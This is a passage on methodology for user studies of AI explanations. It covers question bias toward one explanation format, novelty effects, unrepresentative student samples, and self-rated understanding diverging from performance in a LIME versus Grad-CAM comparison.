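Test questions often favour one explanation by matching its format, as they did in the studies of structured attention graphs and TalkToModel. Collecting questions from users before building the interface would reduce this advantage. The set should also include questions that suit a heatmap, such as whether the classifier responded to the reeds.

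Extra information is easier to overlook when it comes from a person or a chatbot, as in the 2023 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Researchers can read the transcripts of a pilot study and add the most common answers to the page before running the comparison.

A chatbot may also do well at first because people enjoy trying something new. Participants in all of these experiments used the explanations in a single session, so the results don't show what would happen after a month. Researchers could invite people back and record whether they still open the explanation when nobody requires it. They could also repeat the test without help to see how much people remember.

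Students are easy to recruit, but they are usually younger and more used to taking tests than the people who will use the system. An engineering student can quickly learn to read a graph of photographs, but a retired birdwatcher may need longer or give up. If only students are available, researchers should at least measure how much participants know about the subject and about AI, and check whether the result depends on either.

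Finally, people's ratings of their own understanding may not match how well they perform, though researchers often take ratings or preferences as evidence of understanding. At the start of the 2023 experiment, people with LIME maps and people with Grad-CAM maps rated their understanding similarly, at about 4.3 and 4.1 out of 7, but the LIME group chose the best network 38% of the time and the Grad-CAM group 82%. Part of that gap probably came from the maps, since some LIME maps may have contained too little information to identify the best network.
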